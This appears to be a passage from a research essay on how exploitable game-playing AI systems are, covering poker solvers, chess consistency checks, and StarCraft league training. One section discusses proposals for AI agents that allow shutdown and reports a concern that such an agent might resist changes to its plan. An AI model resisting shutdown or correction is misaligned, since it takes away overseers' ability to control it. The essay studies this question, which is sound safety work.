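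Player 1 should stop, since continuing costs at least 2 chips. The value of the game to player 2 is therefore 1. Suppose player 2's strategy is to choose the small pile if player 1 continues. This is a blunder, but the strategy still wins at least 1 chip against any opponent, so its exploitability is zero. Player 1 can't profit from the blunder because reaching the position where player 2 makes it costs too much.

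With the bet implied by the blunder, player 2 gains nothing if player 1 stops and loses 1 if player 1 continues. An observer who took the other side of this bet could never lose. But the observer also wins nothing when player 1 stops, so the combination of stopping and planning to take the small pile passes even Nau and McCardle's test.

Game theorists have proposed stricter versions of Nash equilibrium, called *refinements*, that exclude such plans. A *subgame-perfect* equilibrium must be optimal from every position onward, including positions the players should never reach. In this game we can find it by working backward. Player 2 would take the large pile, so player 1 stops.

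Poker needs a different refinement because a position in the middle of a hand can't be analyzed apart from the hidden cards. A *trembling-hand perfect* equilibrium is the limit of equilibria in which players make every possible mistake with some small probability, as that probability shrinks to zero. If there is any chance that player 1 continues by accident, player 2 earns more on average by planning to take the large pile. When the chance is 1%, that plan earns an average of 1.02 chips, compared with 1.01 for planning to take the small pile.

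CFR is not designed to find such refinements. It weights each regret by the probability that the opponent reaches the position, so player 2 learns almost nothing about the piles once player 1 has learned to stop. Player 2 loses money from this flaw only against opponents who are already making a worse mistake. An exploiter who wants to win has no reason to make that mistake, so they put no pressure on player 2 to fix the flaw.

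### Consistency checks on chess engines

Inconsistencies can also survive in positions that do come up. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) looked for them in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that plays far better than any human. Leela rates each position from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to 1 (a certain win). Nobody knows the exact rating most positions should have, but some pairs of positions must have the same rating.

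Fluri and colleagues used four such rules. Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns or castling rights should not change the rating. Exchanging the two sides' positions, so that White has Black's pieces and Black has White's, should not change the rating of the player to move. If a player has only one legal move, playing it should not change who is winning. Playing Leela's recommended move should not change the rating much. The researchers tested the first rule on 200,000 artificial positions they generated, and each of the others on 400,000 positions from a database of games. The table gives the share of positions in which two ratings that should have matched differed by more than a given amount.

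| Check | Above 0.05 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Sides exchanged | 0.4% | 0.01% | below 0.01% |

Large disagreements were rare, but some were extreme. In one position from a master-level game, Leela put Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0% because White could force checkmate.

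Leela's failures fell slowly as it searched longer. Examining eight times as many positions per decision reduced them by a factor of between 3 and 6.6. Looking for failures deliberately, rather than sampling positions at random, turned up more of the serious ones. In a version of Leela that searched four times as many positions as the standard setting, random sampling found rotated boards with a disagreement above 0.75 in 0.01% of cases. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly modified the positions that produced the largest disagreements, found them in 0.08% to 0.2% of cases over three runs. Stockfish, a rival engine that searches differently, also failed all four kinds of check at least occasionally.

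If Leela bought and sold bets at its own ratings, a customer could buy at the lower of two conflicting ratings, sell at the higher and keep the difference. A chess opponent can't make that trade and gains only when a wrong rating leads to a wrong move. Two conflicting ratings often lead to the same move, and the artificial boards without pawns are rare in serious play. These results concern engines from 2023, and no one had measured their exploitability. The results still show that a program can become superhuman under competitive pressure while its judgments remain open to a Dutch book.

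### Can an agent avoid losses without complete preferences?

The rules of chess and poker rank every possible result. Outside games, an agent might not have a complete ranking, and philosophers disagree about whether the threat of exploitation would force it to adopt one.

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley finds that none of the theorems cited by writers on AI safety establishes the usual claim. In the best known, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences fit the maximization of expected utility if and only if those preferences satisfy four axioms, but their theorem is not about losses. Dutch book arguments do concern losses, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs. The complete class theorem shows that policies which no alternative beats must maximize expected utility, but it assumes that the agent can rank its options.

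Von Neumann and Morgenstern's *completeness* axiom requires that, for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Thornley describes a third possibility, a *preferential gap*. Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them choose the egg. If they still have no preference after the dollar is added, they have a preferential gap.

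A gap in someone's preferences seems to expose them to a money pump. Someone who has an egg and a dollar might swap them for the album, since they don't prefer what they have. They might then swap the album for just an egg, and end up a dollar poorer. *Money-Pump Arguments*, a 2022 book by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, sets a demanding standard for money pumps. The victim must know in advance what choices are coming and still pay for something they could have kept for free. Gustafsson argues that rational preferences must satisfy all four axioms, but his arguments for the other three assume completeness.

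Thornley answers that the owner of the egg can follow a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. Once they have given up the egg and the dollar, they refuse the egg alone and keep the album. They never act against a preference, because they did not prefer the egg to the album. Thornley assumes that the agent has no cycles in its strict preferences, knows which trades are coming, and can plan ahead.

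Sami Petersen's 2023 article *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* develops the idea formally. Petersen distinguishes money pumps in which an agent's preferences force it to lose from those in which they only allow it to. The egg example is of the second kind. Petersen gives a rule that lets an agent choose freely among acceptable plans, provided none of them was previously worse than another available plan. He proves that an agent with incomplete preferences that follows this rule avoids both kinds of money pump, even when it is uncertain about future events.

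Some replies defend completeness directly. One commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* finds it a reasonable assumption and asks for a concrete example of a powerful, economically useful system that lacks it. *Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory II* derives expected utility from immunity to a broad class of Dutch books, and justifies completeness by arguing that an agent has to choose something. Thornley's test with the extra dollar is meant to answer this argument, because a person who arbitrarily picks the album over the egg might do the same after someone adds a dollar to the egg.

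Avoiding losses may have other drawbacks. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) shows that certain incomplete preferences cannot satisfy two attractive principles at once. The first is the independence axiom, under which someone who prefers one option to another must still prefer it when each is mixed with the same third option. Under the second, someone who prefers one gamble to another must prefer some possible result of the first to some possible result of the second. This conflict is a reason to think incomplete preferences irrational, but it doesn't give a trader a way to take money from people who have them.

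In a comment on Petersen's article, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth grants that the agent avoids the losses but argues that its preferences become complete in practice. He says an agent following the rule picks a plan at the start and then behaves as if it had complete preferences that favor the plan, and he holds that only the behavior matters. Petersen had anticipated part of this objection with the example of a mule that can't compare hay with water. Once the mule starts walking toward the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it would have been equally willing to set off toward the water. Petersen also proves limits on how far new choices can reduce the gaps in an agent's preferences.

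A theorem from economics helps to explain the disagreement. Suppose a shopper buys bread on a day when bread costs $3 and cheese costs $2, and buys cheese the next day, when the prices are reversed. The shopper has spent $6 on food that would have cost $4 in the opposite order. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) treats such avoidable spending as a money pump and cites a proof that a record of purchases contains no money pumps if and only if some well-behaved utility function, with money subtracted from it, explains every purchase. But the theorem only covers recorded purchases. A shopper with a preferential gap still buys one thing or the other, and the record doesn't show whether they would have been just as willing to buy the alternative.

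Nau's work falls between these positions. Nau and McCardle deliberately did not assume completeness in 1990, and Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, proved that dropping it from a standard set of axioms leaves an agent whose preferences correspond to a set of expected utilities instead of one. Nau (2011), in *Imprecise Probabilities in Non-cooperative Games*, adds that choosing j over k shows a preference for j only if the agent's preferences are complete. This affects the bets in the prisoner's dilemma and rock-paper-scissors, because an agent whose preferences don't rank j and k might choose j and reasonably refuse the bet.

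The dispute has practical consequences because Thornley hopes to use preferential gaps to build AI agents that allow people to shut them down. Such an agent would have no preference between some outcomes in which its operators press the shutdown button and some in which they don't, so it would have no reason to interfere with the button. Wentworth fears that the agent would choose a plan involving one of these outcomes and then resist attempts to change the plan. Petersen replies that what the agent was willing to do at the outset is the evidence that it has a gap and not a preference. If Thornley and Petersen are right about money pumps, an agent that follows their policies never loses money to an exploiter, so an exploiter would not close these gaps.

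## Must the exploiter see the whole game?

An opponent creates pressure to correct a fault only if it can recognize the situations where the fault occurs and make the moves that exploit it. Most poker programs before Cepheus trained against opponents that often could do neither. The full game was too large to solve, so researchers solved simplified versions in which both players had the same limited view of the cards. Later experiments showed how much the opponent's limited view had mattered by giving the opponent a full view and leaving the learner's unchanged.

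### Solving a smaller game

In Texas hold'em, each player holds two private cards, and five shared cards appear face up over four rounds of betting. An abstraction makes the game smaller by treating different hands as the same. A common method sorts the hands in each round by strength and divides them into equal groups, called *buckets*. The program then plays every hand in a bucket the same way. Using ten buckets per round reduces limit hold'em from about 14 trillion information sets to 57 million.

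CFR can bring exploitability in the abstract game close to zero, but this protects the program only from opponents who use the same buckets. Suppose one bucket contains both strong and middling flushes, and the program calls large bets with all of them. A real opponent can bet with only the strong flushes and will win more when the program calls, whereas an opponent inside the abstraction can't do this because it can't tell the strong flushes from the middling ones.

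Finer abstractions don't reliably solve this problem, though researchers had hoped they would. In 2009, Kevin Waugh and others found that splitting buckets into smaller ones in a toy poker game sometimes made the resulting strategy much more exploitable. These failures are called *abstraction pathologies*. A finer abstraction can represent every strategy that the coarser one could. But CFR optimizes its strategy against abstracted opponents, and that strategy may be a poor choice against opponents who see the whole game.

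Checking whether this happened in limit hold'em required exact best responses in the full game. Johanson and colleagues made the calculation practical in 2011 with four speedups. They went through the public events (the bets and the shared cards) rather than every combination of both players' cards. At each point they looked up the program's probabilities once for each of its possible hands (at most 1,326) and reused them for all the best responder's hands. They estimate that this made the calculation about 110 times faster.

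Ranking the hands at the showdown made that step 7.7 times faster, because the calculation then needed only the total probability of weaker and stronger hands instead of a comparison of every pair. Merging hands that differ only by a swap of suits made the tree of public events 21.5 times smaller. The remaining work split into 24,570 independent pieces of about four and a half minutes each, which would take a single processor 76 days in total.

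An evaluation of more than three dozen strategies found that abstraction pathologies were not common in limit hold'em. For each of four ways of forming buckets, larger abstractions gave less exploitable strategies, although the improvements shrank as the abstractions grew. Matches between programs, such as those in the 2010 competition, had been a poor measure of this progress.

### Overfitting to the abstract game

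The same measurements showed a different problem, which was that exploitability in the full game could start rising partway through a run. In one run with ten buckets, it fell to 277 mbb/g after about 45 minutes, then rose slowly to 305, even though exploitability in the abstract game was still falling. In a run with a different abstraction of the same size, it fell to 241 and then rose to 289.

Johanson and colleagues call this a form of overfitting, by analogy with a model that keeps improving on its training data while getting worse on new data. Early in training, a program corrects mistakes that would cost it money against almost anyone. Later corrections are smaller and depend more on what the opponent can distinguish. They can remove the last weaknesses that an abstracted opponent could exploit while creating others that it can't detect.

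Another of their experiments suggests that solving the abstract game exactly is not even the right goal. They trained a program on slightly false payoffs, with a 7% bonus for the winner of each hand, and measured its exploitability in the real game. The program was exploitable for 261 mbb/g, compared with 267 for one trained on the true payoffs. They suggest that the false payoffs may have masked some of the errors caused by abstraction. The difference is small, but it means that removing one error in a program's reasoning can make the program easier to exploit if other errors remain.

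### CFR-BR

In 2012, Johanson and colleagues developed CFR-BR, in which the learner still uses buckets and updates its strategy with CFR, but its opponent uses every distinction between cards. At each iteration, the opponent plays a best response to the learner's current strategy.

The theorem that connects low regret to low exploitability still applies. It requires both players to have low regret, and a best responder's regret is never above zero because it always chooses the most profitable reply. The learner's regret therefore limits its exploitability in the full game. If the rock-lover trains against an opponent who always plays paper, it can switch to scissors without ever being punished. A best responder would switch to rock at once, and the learner's regret totals would record the loss.

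CFR-BR also makes it less important to average the learner's strategies. If the learner's average regret is at most ε, its average winnings are at least v − ε, where v is the value of the game. Against a best responder it never earns more than v in any iteration, so at most one in ten iterations can have an exploitability above 10ε. Researchers who stop training at a random iteration therefore have at least a 90% chance of getting a strategy with an exploitability of at most 10ε.

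Computing a full best response at every iteration would take far too long, so in the practical version the opponent learns by CFR in the early rounds. At each iteration the program samples some of the shared cards and computes a best response only for the part of the game that follows them. This opponent needs about one gigabyte of memory, whereas an ordinary CFR opponent with a full view of the cards would need 140 terabytes.

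The cleanest test used a two-round version of hold'em, small enough for CFR to train a learner against an opponent that distinguished every hand. With one abstraction, the learner's exploitability was 144 mbb/g if its opponent used the same buckets and 81 if the opponent used none. With another abstraction, the figures were 103 and 25. CFR-BR also reached 81 and 25. Removing only the opponent's buckets therefore cut the learner's exploitability by 44% with the first abstraction and 76% with the second. The rest came from the learner's own buckets, because a program has to play all the hands in a bucket the same way, whatever opponent it trains against.

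The results in full limit hold'em were similar:

| Abstraction | Information sets | CFR (mbb/g) | CFR-BR (mbb/g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 buckets per round | 57 million | 305 | 93 |
| 9,000 buckets, earlier buckets forgotten | 57 million | 289 | 61 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 5.8 billion | 104 | 41 |

Both of the smaller CFR-BR strategies were less exploitable than the CFR strategy with a hundred times as many information sets. Even a strategy with two buckets per round, small enough to fit on a floppy disk, was exploitable for only 218 mbb/g after CFR-BR training. Five of the seven programs measured from the 2010 competition were more exploitable than that.

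However, the safer CFR-BR strategies lost to their CFR counterparts, by 24 to 26 mbb/g with ten buckets and 17 to 19 with 9,000. A CFR strategy is close to an equilibrium of the abstract game, so no other strategy in that abstraction can beat it by much. CFR-BR gives up some of its winnings against abstracted opponents to defend against opponents that see the whole game. The CFR-BR strategies also did worse than the CFR ones against Hyperborean 2011. If these programs had competed for survival by playing one another, the more exploitable ones would have won, because such competition selects for resistance only to attacks that the rivals can carry out.

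### Local best response in no-limit poker

In no-limit poker, players choose the size of their bets. The two-player game has more than 10^160 decision points, so nobody can compute an exact best response to a serious program. Programs of the 2010s abstracted the bets as well as the cards. They allowed for a few bet sizes, usually fractions or multiples of the pot, and treated any other bet as if it were a similar size on the list.

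Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tested such programs with a simpler exploiter called *local best response* (LBR). LBR can look up the program's strategy. It starts by treating all the program's possible hands as equally likely. After each of the program's actions, it raises the probability of the hands with which the program takes that action more often. It then compares its options, assuming that nobody will bet again after the program responds.

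Suppose the pot holds 10 big blinds and LBR has a 40% chance of winning. Checking is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4 big blinds. If LBR bets 10, the program will fold half the time. It will keep its better hands, so LBR's chance of winning falls to 30% if the program calls. The bet is worth

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 10) = 4.5

big blinds, so LBR bets. Because LBR follows the rules of the game, it can't win more on average than the best response would. Its winnings are therefore a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

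How close LBR's bound comes to a player's true exploitability depends on how well LBR plays. A player who always calls loses about 50 big blinds per hand to a best responder, which waits for all the cards and then bets everything if it is the favorite. LBR won only 34 when it could bet in every round, because it bet everything as soon as its chance of winning passed 50%. It won 49 when Lisý and Bowling made it wait until the last two rounds to bet.

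The table shows LBR's winnings in mbb/g against four competition programs and a fifth program called Full Cards. Full Cards distinguishes every hand but plans for only two bet sizes, the size of the pot and all-in. In the last two columns, LBR could bet only in the last two rounds.

| Program | No bets, only fold or call | Pot-sized and all-in bets | 56 bet sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 | 4,040 | 5,062 |
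| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 3,852 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 522 | 4,020 | 3,763 |
| Act1 2016 | 407 | 2,597 | 3,302 |
| Full Cards | −424 | −536 | 2,403 |

Each competition program would lose more than 3,180 mbb/g to its best responder, over four times what it would lose by folding every hand. Slumbot and Act1 placed second and third in the 2016 competition, where every match among the top three programs was decided by less than 24 mbb/g. Slumbot beat Act1 there, but LBR won more from Slumbot than from Act1.

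Most of the competition programs' losses came from their card abstractions. LBR won thousands of mbb/g from these programs with pot-sized and all-in bets, which their betting abstractions almost always included, so they rarely had to round its bets to other sizes. When LBR used only bets in Hyperborean 2014's abstraction, it won about as much as it did with all 56 sizes.

Full Cards had the opposite weakness. An exact best responder that used only the bets in its abstraction could win just 90 mbb/g from it. But LBR won 2,403 with other bet sizes, and 1,849 with a short list that included bets of two, four and eight times the pot. A program that treats a very large bet as a pot-sized one will call with hands that are too weak. Full Cards had learned to resist an opponent who could see every card but could make only a few bets. The opponent used in training needs the moves that future opponents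 will have, as well as their information.

### DeepStack

In *DeepStack*, Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) avoided rounding by calculating a new strategy for each decision. Their program, DeepStack, tracks how likely it would be to hold each possible hand, given its own play so far, and keeps a limit on how much the opponent should be able to win with each hand they might hold. When it acts, it runs a version of CFR from the actual pot and shared cards, looking for a strategy that respects those limits. A neural network estimates what happens beyond the end of the betting round, except late in the hand, when the program can solve the rest of the game.

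Moravčík and colleagues proved that this method approaches an equilibrium as the network's errors shrink and the number of CFR iterations grows. But the guarantee doesn't cover the program they tested, which considered only a few bet sizes at each step to save time. So they needed other evidence of how exploitable it was.

Moravčík and colleagues tested LBR against DeepStack in four settings, and LBR lost in all of them, by between 383 and 775 mbb/g. DeepStack also beat a group of 33 professional players by 486 mbb/g over 44,852 hands, after a correction for luck. DeepStack did much better than earlier programs, but these results put no upper limit on its exploitability. LBR had also lost to Full Cards, by 536 mbb/g, when both kept to the same few bets, even though an exact best responder could beat Full Cards by 90 mbb/g with those bets. Moravčík and colleagues conclude only that finding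 DeepStack's flaws would take a more sophisticated search.

The professionals' results don't settle the question either. In 2015, Claudico, an earlier program that used abstraction, lost to a team of professionals by 91 mbb/g. If it was about as exploitable as the programs tested with LBR, the professionals won only a few percent of what they could have.

### Libratus

Human opponents can still help find weaknesses. In January 2017, the program Libratus played 120,000 hands against four leading specialists in two-player no-limit hold'em and won by 147 mbb/g. Brown and Sandholm (2017), who built it, used the professionals' bets to decide which parts of its strategy to improve.

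Before the match, Libratus calculated a strategy for an abstraction of the whole game. Brown and Sandholm call this strategy the *blueprint*. It was detailed in the first two betting rounds and coarse in the last two. Early in each hand, Libratus followed the blueprint and rounded unfamiliar bets to sizes the blueprint included. Rounding a $101 bet to $100 does little harm, but rounding $150 to $100 does more. Later in the hand, Libratus solved the rest of the game in real time without grouping any cards. If the opponent then made an unfamiliar bet, Libratus solved the game again with that bet included. In smaller games where Brown and Sandholm could compute exploitability, solving again reduced exploitability more than tenfold compared with rounding.

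A program that solves only the rest of a hand can become easier to exploit if it assumes that its opponent has played as the blueprint predicts. In one of the small games, this assumption made the strategy far more exploitable than the blueprint alone. A safer method lets the simulated opponent refuse to continue and take what its hand would have earned under the blueprint. The new strategy must then work against whatever hands the opponent chooses to continue with. Libratus made the assumption once, when it first reached the third round, and used the safer method after that.

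The blueprint still had gaps between its bet sizes in the early rounds. Each day, Libratus recorded which first-round bets the professionals used most and how far each was from the nearest size in the blueprint. Overnight, it calculated responses to several of these bets. By morning, it had updated the blueprint with the responses that were close enough to a solution.

Libratus used the professionals' bets to find gaps in its blueprint, then computed its responses through self-play rather than learning a counterstrategy to those players. Most of these calculations also included a standard bet size, so that the response would not depend on the opponent always making the new bet. Brown and Sandholm say that the repairs therefore work against all opponents. An exploiter who sees only part of the game can help in this way if the learner uses each attack to locate a weakness and then solves the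 surrounding situation. However, the repairs covered only the early bets that the four professionals made often, and Brown and Sandholm did not measure the exploitability of the full program.

### Exploiting weak opponents safely

Libratus mostly avoided exploiting its opponents' mistakes, because doing so would have opened it to exploitation. Several programs from 2026 are designed to win more from weak opponents at limited risk, mostly in Leduc hold'em, where researchers can compute exact best responses.

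One approach trains a neural network to recognize an opponent's habits. *StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) tested such a network against twelve flawed opponents. It earned an average of 106 mbb/g more than equilibrium play would have, and 821 more against the most reckless raiser. But it earned 171 less than equilibrium play against an opponent who called slightly too often, and 50 less against an equilibrium strategy. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) trained a network partly against weak players. The network won about 1,100 mbb/g from them, roughly twice as much as a similar program without that training. It nearly broke even against an equilibrium strategy, but that is weak evidence of safety, since a player who always chooses rock in rock-paper-scissors also breaks even against equilibrium play, yet is easy to beat.

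Another approach limits how far a program may depart from a safe strategy. *SafeAdapt-Poker* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a program a fixed allowance of deviation for each session, and the program must decide when to use it. In Leduc, the program gained nearly six times as much against weak opponents as it lost against the worst opponent in the test. When good opportunities came late in a session, it took 78% of them, compared with 63% for a version that ignored the value of saving its allowance.

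*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) checks the finished strategy itself. The program records how often the opponent takes each action in twelve groups of similar situations. It treats a difference from equilibrium as real only when the statistical evidence is strong, and then assumes the smallest difference that fits the data. These estimates form a model of the opponent. The program then solves a modified game in which the opponent follows the model with probability p and plays freely otherwise. The result ranges from equilibrium play when p is 0 to a best response to the model when p is 1. This technique, called a *restricted Nash response*, dates from 2007. Against one opponent, with an exact model and p set to 0.5, the strategy gained 46% as much as a best response and was only 6% as exploitable.

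Before using a new strategy, the program computes an exact best response to it and rejects the strategy if its exploitability is over a set budget. A mistaken model can therefore reduce the program's winnings, but it can't push the risk over the budget. Li and Huang compared several methods against 24 opponents, with a budget of 0.15 chips per hand:

| Method | Average gain over equilibrium play | Highest exploitability |
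|---|---|---|
| Best response to the opponent's true strategy | 1.169 | 6.11 |
| Half equilibrium play, half best response to the model | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response with p fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| Restricted response with the budget check | 0.209 | 0.150 |

The half-and-half mixture gained slightly more than the checked strategy but was almost fourteen times as exploitable. A best response to the model is an extreme strategy, and the mixture plays it in half of all hands with no defense against a counter-strategy. Fixing p at 0.5 happened to be safe against these opponents, but in another test a fixed value of 0.7 far exceeded the budget.

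Li and Huang also tested the program against opponents that showed a weakness as bait and then switched to a best response. With a budget, the program lost 0.009 chips per hand to them. Without one, it lost 1.25.

The check is quick in Leduc, where computing a best response takes about three thousandths of a second. In limit hold'em it took 76 processor-days in 2011, and in no-limit poker a program would have to rely on something like LBR, which can miss weaknesses. Finding the opponent's faults is also slow. In a larger version of Leduc, Li and Huang built three opponents with isolated blunders. A fully informed best responder would win at least 1.30 chips per hand against them, but Li and Huang's program won nothing extra in 800 hands because the blunders came up too rarely for it to confirm them.

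Exploiters that have to protect themselves therefore put much less pressure on an opponent than a best responder does. Across the 24 opponents in the main test, the checked program won about 18% of what a best responder could have, and it reliably exploited only 13 of them. The best responder in CFR-BR can exploit every fault because it has no money of its own to lose and never has to discover the learner's strategy by playing.

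## What do dedicated exploiters add to a learning agent?

In games much larger than limit hold'em, nobody can compute an exact best response, so methods like CFR-BR can't be used. Researchers can instead train an *exploiter* to look for the learner's faults. An exploiter is trained only to beat one particular agent or population, whether or not it plays well against others. Several training methods make the learner play against exploiters so that it has to correct the faults they find.

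### Why self-play can go in circles

In the simplest kind of self-play, an agent trains against its own latest version. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), an article about the company's agent for the video game StarCraft II, uses rock-paper-scissors to show how this can fail. An agent that prefers rock learns to play paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each version beats the one before it, but the agent forgets how to beat older versions. If each version plays only one move, each is completely exploitable, however long training lasts.

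*Fictitious play*, a method from 1951, prevents this by computing a best response at each iteration to the average of all the player's earlier strategies, as if the opponent picked one of them at random before each game. In two-player zero-sum games, the exploitability of this average approaches zero (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025, *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*).

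Suppose a player starts with rock, which is exploitable for 1 unit per round. The best response is paper, so the player's average becomes half rock and half paper, which is exploitable for 0.5. Paper is still the best response, so the average becomes one third rock and two thirds paper, which is exploitable for 0.33. Paper and scissors now do equally well against the average. If the player chooses scissors, exploitability falls to 0.25, but if it chooses paper, exploitability rises to 0.5. The average's exploitability approaches zero over time, but it can rise at individual steps.

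*Double oracle*, from 2003, keeps a population of strategies instead of an average. It computes an equilibrium of the *metagame*, the small game of choosing among those strategies. It then finds a best response to this equilibrium, adds it to the population, and solves the metagame again. The process stops when the best response earns no more than the strategies already in the population, because the equilibrium then can't be exploited. A finite game has finitely many strategies, so the process must eventually stop.

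Exploitability can rise sharply as exploiters join the population, before it falls. For example, suppose scissors wins 3 units from paper in rock-paper-scissors, while the other two winning moves win 1. A population containing only rock is exploitable for 1, by paper. After paper joins, the metagame's equilibrium is to play paper every time, which is exploitable for 3, by scissors. Once scissors joins, the equilibrium is to play rock 60% of the time and paper and scissors 20% each, and exploitability drops to zero. Adding paper fixed the first weakness but opened a worse one, because the metagame's equilibrium protects only against strategies already in the population.

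The guarantee is also weak in practice, because even small poker games have far too many complete plans to add them all. Brian Hu Zhang and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2024 that double oracle can need exponentially many iterations in some zero-sum games.

Both methods have versions for games too large for strategies to be stored in tables. *Policy-space response oracles* (PSRO), from 2017, follows double oracle but uses reinforcement learning to train each new best response. ("Policy" means strategy, and an "oracle" is a procedure that supplies a best response.) *Neural fictitious self-play* adapts fictitious play in a similar way. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016), Johannes Heinrich and David Silver found that the method reliably approached equilibrium in a small poker game, while a standard single-agent algorithm did not.

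The convergence proofs assume that each new strategy is a best response. Reinforcement learning only approximates one, so a trained exploiter may fail to win because the population is unexploitable or because the exploiter missed a weakness.

### AlphaStar's league

In StarCraft II, players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings, and each player sees only the parts of the map near their own units. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes how they trained AlphaStar to play the game. The agent has about 10^26 possible actions at each step, and a game lasts thousands of steps, so they first trained a network to imitate 971,000 recorded games between people. They then improved the network with reinforcement learning, penalizing it for moving too far from human play.

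DeepMind found that even fictitious self-play did not produce strong agents in StarCraft. It compares its solution to practicing with a friend who plays a particular strategy to expose your flaws, rather than to beat as many people as possible. Vinyals and colleagues built a *league* of three types of agent, which regularly adds frozen copies of its members as new opponents:

| Agent | Opponents | When a frozen copy joins the league | Reset to the human-imitating network |
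|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | Itself (35% of games), all past players (50%), and past main agents it can no longer beat and past main exploiters (15%) | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
| Main exploiter | The current main agents, with some games against their past versions if it rarely wins | When it beats all the main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | Every time |
| League exploiter | All past players | When it beats every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | A quarter of the time |

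Resetting an exploiter makes it start a new search instead of refining its last attack. League exploiters look for strategies that no agent in the league can beat, even if those strategies have weaknesses.

Main agents play more often against the past players they find hardest to beat. If an agent beats an opponent with probability x, it selects that opponent with a probability proportional to (1 − x)^p, where a larger p concentrates play on the hardest opponents. With p = 2, an opponent that the agent beats half the time has a weight of 0.25, and one that it beats 90% of the time has a weight of 0.01, so the agent plays the harder opponent 25 times as often. Vinyals and colleagues wanted the agent to learn from rare but effective attacks. If one player in a hundred beats the agent every time and the agent chooses opponents evenly, it loses only 1% of its games to that player, and those losses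 have little effect on its training.

The full league had three main agents (one for each playable race), three main exploiters and six league exploiters. It produced almost 900 players over 44 days. The final agents ranked above 99.8% of active human players on the official server.

### How much did the exploiters help?

Vinyals and colleagues measured the exploiters' contribution by training smaller leagues and comparing their main agents' Elo ratings, which rise more for wins over stronger opponents. Main agents trained without exploiters scored 1540. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1824.

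These experiments used one map, one race and a shorter training run. The test opponents were 17 agents trained to follow particular strategies, plus 20 main agents and 20 league exploiters from early in the full training run. The test may therefore have favored a league that contained league exploiters.

Elo also measures general strength, which can hide a serious weakness, so the researchers compared whole leagues by *relative population performance*. This is how often one league would beat another if each used the best mixture of its own players. The three leagues scored between 6% and 62%. The measure is closer to exploitability than Elo is, because each mixture can be chosen to exploit the other league's weaknesses. But it includes only attacks that one of the leagues has already learned, so it can't reveal a weakness that all of them share.

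Vinyals and colleagues give other evidence that the main agents became harder to exploit. During the full run, the main exploiters did worse over time, while the main agents did better against opponents they had never trained with. New main agents also consistently beat old ones. The researchers counted about three million rock-paper-scissors cycles in the league that involved an exploiter, but around 200 among main agents alone.

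In its ranked games against people, AlphaStar played anonymously, so its opponents could not study it over many games. Vinyals and colleagues say that these conditions "do not directly measure AlphaStar's susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play". Replays of the games still show some weaknesses. Huang, Wu and colleagues, in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, point out that strong players beat AlphaStar easily with unusual strategies such as the "cannon rush", an early attack with defensive towers built near the opponent's base. They also found that AlphaStar rarely scouted effectively, so it often didn't know what its opponent was doing.

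### Later leagues

When exploiters win less often, the main agent may have become more robust, or the exploiters may have become worse at finding its weaknesses. Two later projects at the Chinese company Tencent suggest that the second explanation can be correct.

*TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) copied AlphaStar's league with far less computing power. Shorter training periods left the exploiters too weak to catch up with a main agent that never reset, and the problem got worse as training went on. Within five days, nearly all the agents in the league were using the same few military units. The researchers added three new types of exploiter. The first started from networks trained on human games that featured a particular unit or strategy. The second continued from the past exploiter that had done best against the main agent, and the third from one that had won between 20% and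 50% of its games against the main agent.

The new league used a much wider range of units, and its main agent lost only one game to three ranked human players. Han and colleagues left out league exploiters. They suspected that the same number of extra self-play games would have helped AlphaStar about as much, but they didn't test this.

Strong exploiters also taught the main agent a bad habit. One exploiter walled off its base and then attacked with flying units. For a while, the main agent built anti-aircraft defenses against any opponent who built a wall, before seeing any sign of an air force. This worked well against that exploiter but wasted resources against other opponents who built walls. Han and colleagues describe this as overfitting, and it resembles what happened to the rock-lover that trained against constant paper.

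Huang and colleagues found that exploiters in their own copy of AlphaStar's league gradually lost the ability to beat the main agent. They thought the whole space of strategies had become too hard to search, so their system, ROA-Star, keeps AlphaStar's exploiters but adds others that must each follow a particular opening, described by the first 20 units and buildings and by some totals for the whole game. Some of these new exploiters start from the main agent's current network and practice the openings with which it wins most often, to find small tactical errors. Others start from the human-imitating network and use openings that the main agent plays badly, to find strategies it has neglected.

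Huang and colleagues trained both leagues for ten days with equal computing power, then tested each main agent against every player from both leagues. The copy of AlphaStar won 70% of its games on average but only 1% against its toughest opponent. ROA-Star won 84% on average and 44% against its toughest opponent. Part of the improvement came from also training the agents to scout and predict what the opponent was building. In a shorter test without that training, the worst-case win rate was still highest with directed exploiters, followed by exploiters with random openings and then AlphaStar's exploiters.

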